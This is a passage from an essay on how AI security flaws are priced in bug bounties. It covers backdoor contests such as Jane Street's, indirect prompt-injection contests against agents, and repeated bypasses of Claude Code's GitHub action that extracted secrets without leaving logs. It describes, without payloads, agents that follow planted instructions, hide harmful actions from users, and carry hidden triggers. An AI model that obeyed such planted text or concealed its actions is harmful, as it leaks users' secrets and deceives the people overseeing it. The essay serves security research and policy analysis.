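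Bug bounties remove much of this difficulty. The vendor publishes its prices, reproduces the demonstration on its own product and wants to fix the flaw, so a patch does not ruin the sale.

### Poisoning: proof may require the attack

A backdoored model is easy to define because a file of weights and a trigger describe it completely. Anyone who has both can check that the backdoor works with a few prompts, but obtaining the trigger honestly is difficult.

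A researcher who believes that a developer's filters would let poisoned documents through could prove it on the real model only by publishing the documents, waiting for the developer to collect them, and checking whether the finished model misbehaves. By then the researcher would have planted a backdoor in a product that other people use. *Automating Novel Prompt Injection Discovery for Mozilla's 0din*, a bounty hunter's post about jailbreaks, notes that content manipulation pays more but calls poisoning a frontier model "not something I am comfortable attempting". Mozilla's 0DIN programme also wouldn't pay a researcher who had contributed to the flaw.

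The alternative is to find a backdoor that somebody else planted, which contests suggest is hard. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to plant the backdoors, and gave contestants the full weights and online access.

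*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people solved a small warm-up model, three found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and it was easier to find than the firm intended because other mentions of pi often set it off. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant describes making progress only by analysing the models' internals, after trying prompts had failed. Outsiders can't analyse the internals of most commercial models, and they don't know in advance that there is a backdoor to find.

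The delay between planting a backdoor and its taking effect makes a sale even harder. A document published today might influence a model released a year from now, if the developer collects it, it passes the filters and the backdoor survives later training. A criminal buyer would be paying for something that may never work. An earlier edition of *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) credits the security researcher Mark Dowd with the point that an exploit loses value from the start if its owner can't maintain it. If a backdoor stops working, the poisoner has to wait for the next training run to fix it. A backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues built is an exception, because the attacker can keep changing the script that the agent downloads.

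It is also unclear who would pay to remove a backdoor. If a poisoned agent leaks a company's access key, the logs contain the same tool call that a hostile email would have produced. The company will probably blame the email, or the agent's general unreliability, and the developer may never hear about it. Anyone who did suspect the training data would have to trace the behaviour to particular documents, and the documents to an anonymous author. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and harm from a backdoor could easily be all three.

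### Tool use: too many sellers

Hijacked agents come much closer to meeting the first two conditions. A researcher can identify the product, the planted text and the harmful action in a report, and a program can check whether the action took place. The low prices probably have more to do with how many people can supply such reports.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The 464 participants competed for shares of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. There were 8,648 successes, or about $4.60 of prize money each. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that an earlier Gray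 Swan contest paid $171,000 for about 62,000 successes, or $2.76 each.

These averages aren't market prices, since contestants also compete for reputation and many of the attacks were variations of one another. But in the later contest, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models.

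The contest also made attacking easier than it would be in practice. Contestants could read the whole conversation that led up to the attack and knew which tool call to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper limit. The rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Vendors can now produce many attacks themselves. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trains to attack its other models. In a copy of the test's setting, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in a small share. OpenAI uses these attacks in training. An early version discovered a technique that worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but it works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider trying to sell that technique would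 have competed with attacks OpenAI was already producing, and the technique would have lost value with the next release.

Working attacks on the most resistant models are becoming scarce enough to be worth something. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's figures from December 2026. Within 15 attacks, testers hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. An attack on Nemotron is worth little to anyone who can simply write another.

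### What one report is worth to a vendor

An invented example shows how the price depends on the other two conditions, who bears the loss and how long the fix lasts. Suppose that hijacking a certain agent would cause $1 million in losses and has a 5% chance of happening in the next year. The vendor would bear 10% of the losses, through refunds and lost business, and its customers would bear the rest. A researcher reports one way of hijacking the agent, and the fix removes 20% of the risk.

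expected loss = $1,000,000 × 0.05 = $50,000

vendor's share = $50,000 × 0.10 = $5,000

value of the report to the vendor = $5,000 × 0.20 = $1,000

If the fix were complete, the report would be worth $5,000. These amounts are the most the vendor could sensibly pay, before counting the cost of the repair, and it would pay less if ten other researchers were about to report the same thing. The partial fix also saves the customers $9,000, but they don't take part in the sale.

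Checking reports can cost a vendor more than the genuine ones are worth. If each report took $100 of staff time to check and one in twenty were genuine, the vendor would spend $2,000 to find one report worth $1,000. AI has made worthless reports much easier to write. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which studies how anti-spam measures affect vendors' profits, cites Bugcrowd's March 2026 policy changes against such reports and a new requirement at HackerOne.

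The same arithmetic explains much of why so little is said about poisoning. If people trace the harm back to the training data only one time in ten, the vendor's expected share of the loss falls from 10% to 1%, and even a complete fix is worth only $500 to the vendor. Nobody has a sound basis for the 5% either.

*Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, compares cash machine fraud in several countries to show what happens when losses fall on the wrong party. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

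The customers in the invoice attack are in much the same position as the British cardholders, since they approved the transfers themselves.

### Paying for each bypass

The hypothetical fix removes 20% of the risk because it stops one variant of the attack. Elad Meged of Novee Security, who repeatedly got past Anthropic's repairs to Claude Code's GitHub action, thinks paying for such fixes one at a time also helps researchers find the next attack. He told Help Net Security that each patch showed his team what Anthropic now considered safe, and therefore where to look next. The attacks also became harder to detect with each round. The last one recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing anything or leaving a log entry.

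A bounty rewards a specific bug, so a vendor can pay generously for every report and still treat each one as an isolated case. Meged calls this "a perverse signal" because each payment suggests that the vendor considers the matter closed when the underlying exposure remains. He contrasts it with Google's advisory, which identified the design problem by describing the change to Gemini CLI as an update to the program's trust model. But he also says that paying is the right thing to do, that Anthropic treated him well, and that he doesn't suspect bad faith.

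Some arithmetic supports his objection. If each fix removes 20% of the remaining risk, five fixes leave 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the original risk. More could remain if attackers move to the routes that are still open, as Meged did. Anderson made a similar point about conventional software by imagining a lone attacker against a defender with ten thousand times as many hours for testing. The defender finds far more bugs but probably not the one the attacker found.

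Still, the repeated payments revealed the pattern. The vendor could avoid the false signal by recording related reports under one open design problem and closing it only when the design changes.

### Whether the low prices are correct

Vendors may pay little because the losses are small. Public records contain almost no confirmed thefts through hijacked agents and no confirmed poisoning of a commercial language model. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 incidents from a public database that ran to the end of 2024. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, while security attacks and unreliable performance together made up 29%. Anderson's example of American banks also shows that low spending on security isn't necessarily a sign of neglect.

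But the database depends heavily on news coverage, which misses flaws that vendors fix quietly and attackers whom nobody notices. It also stops before agents with wide permissions became common. A short record without losses is weak evidence in any case. With the 5% yearly risk in the invented example, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no loss in ten years (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), even though the expected loss is $50,000 a year. Small losses may well justify some of today's prices for hijacked agents, but they can't justify the part of the discount that comes from leaving the customers' 90% out of the calculation.

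A better explanation for tool use is that vendors already price these flaws by their effects, so a vendor that pays for reports of data theft doesn't need a separate price for the prompt injection that caused it. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, vendors accepted 91% of the AI flaws described by the security goal they violate, compared with 71% of those described as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of unlisted harmful agent actions if they show plausible and material harm.

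Paying for an attack according to its effect seems to work in some cases, and it is the main reason some of these attacks have a price. It works less well for a design weakness, which has many possible effects, or for a technique that works on five companies' agents, since each company pays only for the effect on its own. It hardly helps with poisoning. A vendor might pay well for a trigger that made its model leak data, but an honest researcher would first have to find one.

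The reasons vendors give for excluding AI flaws also suggest that exclusion doesn't depend only on a flaw's effects. Five policies mention that the result can't be reproduced consistently, and two mention that the vendor can't fix the flaw directly. A flaw can be excluded for either reason even if it can do serious harm.

The two classes may also be priced this way because the market is young. The trade in conventional exploits looked much the same twenty years ago. The notice for economist Rainer Böhme's 2005 lecture at 22C3, *Vulnerability markets*, called the market for vulnerability information "neither structured nor liquid". That year, a researcher tried to auction a Microsoft Excel flaw on eBay, and bidding had reached about $1,200 when the listing came down. Miller wrote in 2007 that vendors didn't normally pay for flaws in their own products.

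Vendors are changing their AI policies quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, most from 2023 onwards. Prize money is rising too. The first edition of Gray Swan's contest offered $40,000, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* (2026) announced a challenge worth $300,000 in October 2026. As the best models become harder to hijack, the price of a working attack on them should rise, as it presumably did for phones.

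Age is a weaker explanation for the pricing of poisoning. Microsoft offered as much as $30,000 for it in 2024 and has since removed the listed price. Besides 0DIN, the Russian technology company Yandex also rewards reports of data poisoning and other attacks on model training, which it lists in *AI / ML Security*. But listing more prices won't give researchers a way to prove the flaw without carrying out the attack.

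### Paying for classes of flaw

Meged's criticism suggests paying for the weakness behind a series of attacks. Anderson noted that a single change can sometimes remove many bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a common kind of memory error throughout a program. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes research with economists and policy specialists from MIT and Harvard, reports that rewarding tools and techniques for finding flaws shrinks attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently.

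*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a personal blog post, proposes paying five to ten times as much for a new kind of attack as for a known one. In the invented example, a complete fix was similarly worth five times as much as the partial one. The hard part is deciding what counts as a new class before anyone knows whether one repair will cover it. A vendor could pay once for the report and again if the eventual repair also stops related attacks, though the researcher would have to trust the vendor to test this fairly.

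The same post proposes linking the payment to the measured success rate, with a record of the model version, the tools and at least 20 attempts. This is fairer than OpenAI's requirement that a hijack work half the time. But the post overstates the danger when it says that an agent making a million tool calls a day would make 80,000 unauthorised transfers if an attack worked 8% of the time, because that assumes the agent reads hostile text before every call.

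When a technique works on several vendors' agents, the vendors should share the cost of buying it, and something like a shared buyer now exists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Reflection, the AI developer behind the model, and other frontier labs are jointly sponsoring a public Gray Swan bounty for prompt injections against agents as customers use them. Dziemian and colleagues gave each lab the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI.

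*Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (2021) proposed an industry-wide fund to buy flaws in conventional software where vendors don't pay for them. It estimated that buying 81% of the medium to critical flaws of 2020 would have cost about $1.7 billion. Buying most of a year's flaws makes sense when the supply is limited, but much less sense for prompt injections, because contestants kept finding more of them at a steady rate.

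### Sanctioned test models

Vendors can make testing safer by giving researchers a copy of the product to attack. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* recommends one that is close to the real product but filled with dummy data that the vendor can reset. It also advises vendors to freeze non-critical updates while the bounty runs. The freeze matters for agents because a model update alone may stop an attack from working.

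For poisoning, organisers can plant the backdoors themselves and pay people to find them, as Jane Street did. An earlier contest, described in *Competition Report* (2024), offered $7,000 for triggers hidden in five poisoned models. Submitted triggers had to be 5 to 15 tokens long. Such contests pay for skill at detecting backdoors, which is useful and otherwise unrewarded, but they don't show whether a vendor's own model is clean.

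A developer could also test the route into its data by letting researchers submit marked documents to a separate copy of its collection and filtering software, and paying for those that get through. Graf and colleagues ran a similar test on the public software behind the Dolma 3 dataset. With a larger budget, the developer could train a small model on the surviving documents and then delete the model. Such tests would let researchers prove a flaw without carrying out the attack, and would be cheap compared with a full training run. The developer would have to reveal something about its filters, which may be why no such programme appears among the published bounties.

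### Liability and disclosure

Making vendors responsible for more of the loss would raise prices directly. If the vendor in the invented example bore 50% of the losses instead of 10%, the same partial fix would be worth $5,000 to it. The cash machines are good evidence that such changes affect behaviour. Anderson also describes a proposal by the economist Hal Varian to make network operators pay for floods of hostile traffic that start on their networks, so that they would press their users to install protection.

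Responsibility for an agent is harder to assign, because one company may have trained the model, another built the harness and a third supplied the tool that carried the hostile text. Piao and colleagues point out that a company building on another company's model may receive reports of flaws it can't control, and that researchers may not know which company to tell. Holding the seller of the agent liable would at least be clear, and the seller could try to recover its losses from its suppliers. This would do little about poisoning, because a court can't assign a loss that nobody has traced.

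Mandatory disclosure addresses a different problem, which is that companies buying agents can't see how often each one follows planted instructions. Anderson borrows an example from economics of a similar market, in which half the used cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers won't pay $3,000 for a car that may be a bad one, so owners of good cars withdraw and the price falls to $1,000. If vendors of agents had to publish measured attack success rates, and the number of reports they had paid for on the same weakness, customers could favour the more resistant product. A vendor would then lose sales by leaving a weakness unfixed, even if it never paid for the resulting theft.

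Publishing an unrepaired weakness also helps attackers, so any such rule would need a delay, and vendors would still have to be honest about what a repair achieved. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* suggests that the notice state the remaining success rate and whether the weakness may return in a later model. For poisoned models, there is usually nothing to disclose until somebody finds the backdoor. Before then, a rule could at most require an account of where the training data came from.

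Raising prices without such rules could do harm. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* compared two ways of handling reports of conventional flaws. Either a public body checks each report and warns everybody without paying the finder, or a company pays the finder and warns only its own clients. An unregulated market of the second kind nearly always left society worse off than the public body did.

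Böhme also proposed contracts that pay out when a particular security event happens, which Miller thought might suit researchers. Someone who had found a flaw could buy the contracts, publish the flaw and collect, without first showing it to a buyer. This would be dangerous for training data, because a contract that paid out when somebody found a backdoor in a named model would give researchers a reason to look for one but would also pay anyone who had planted it.
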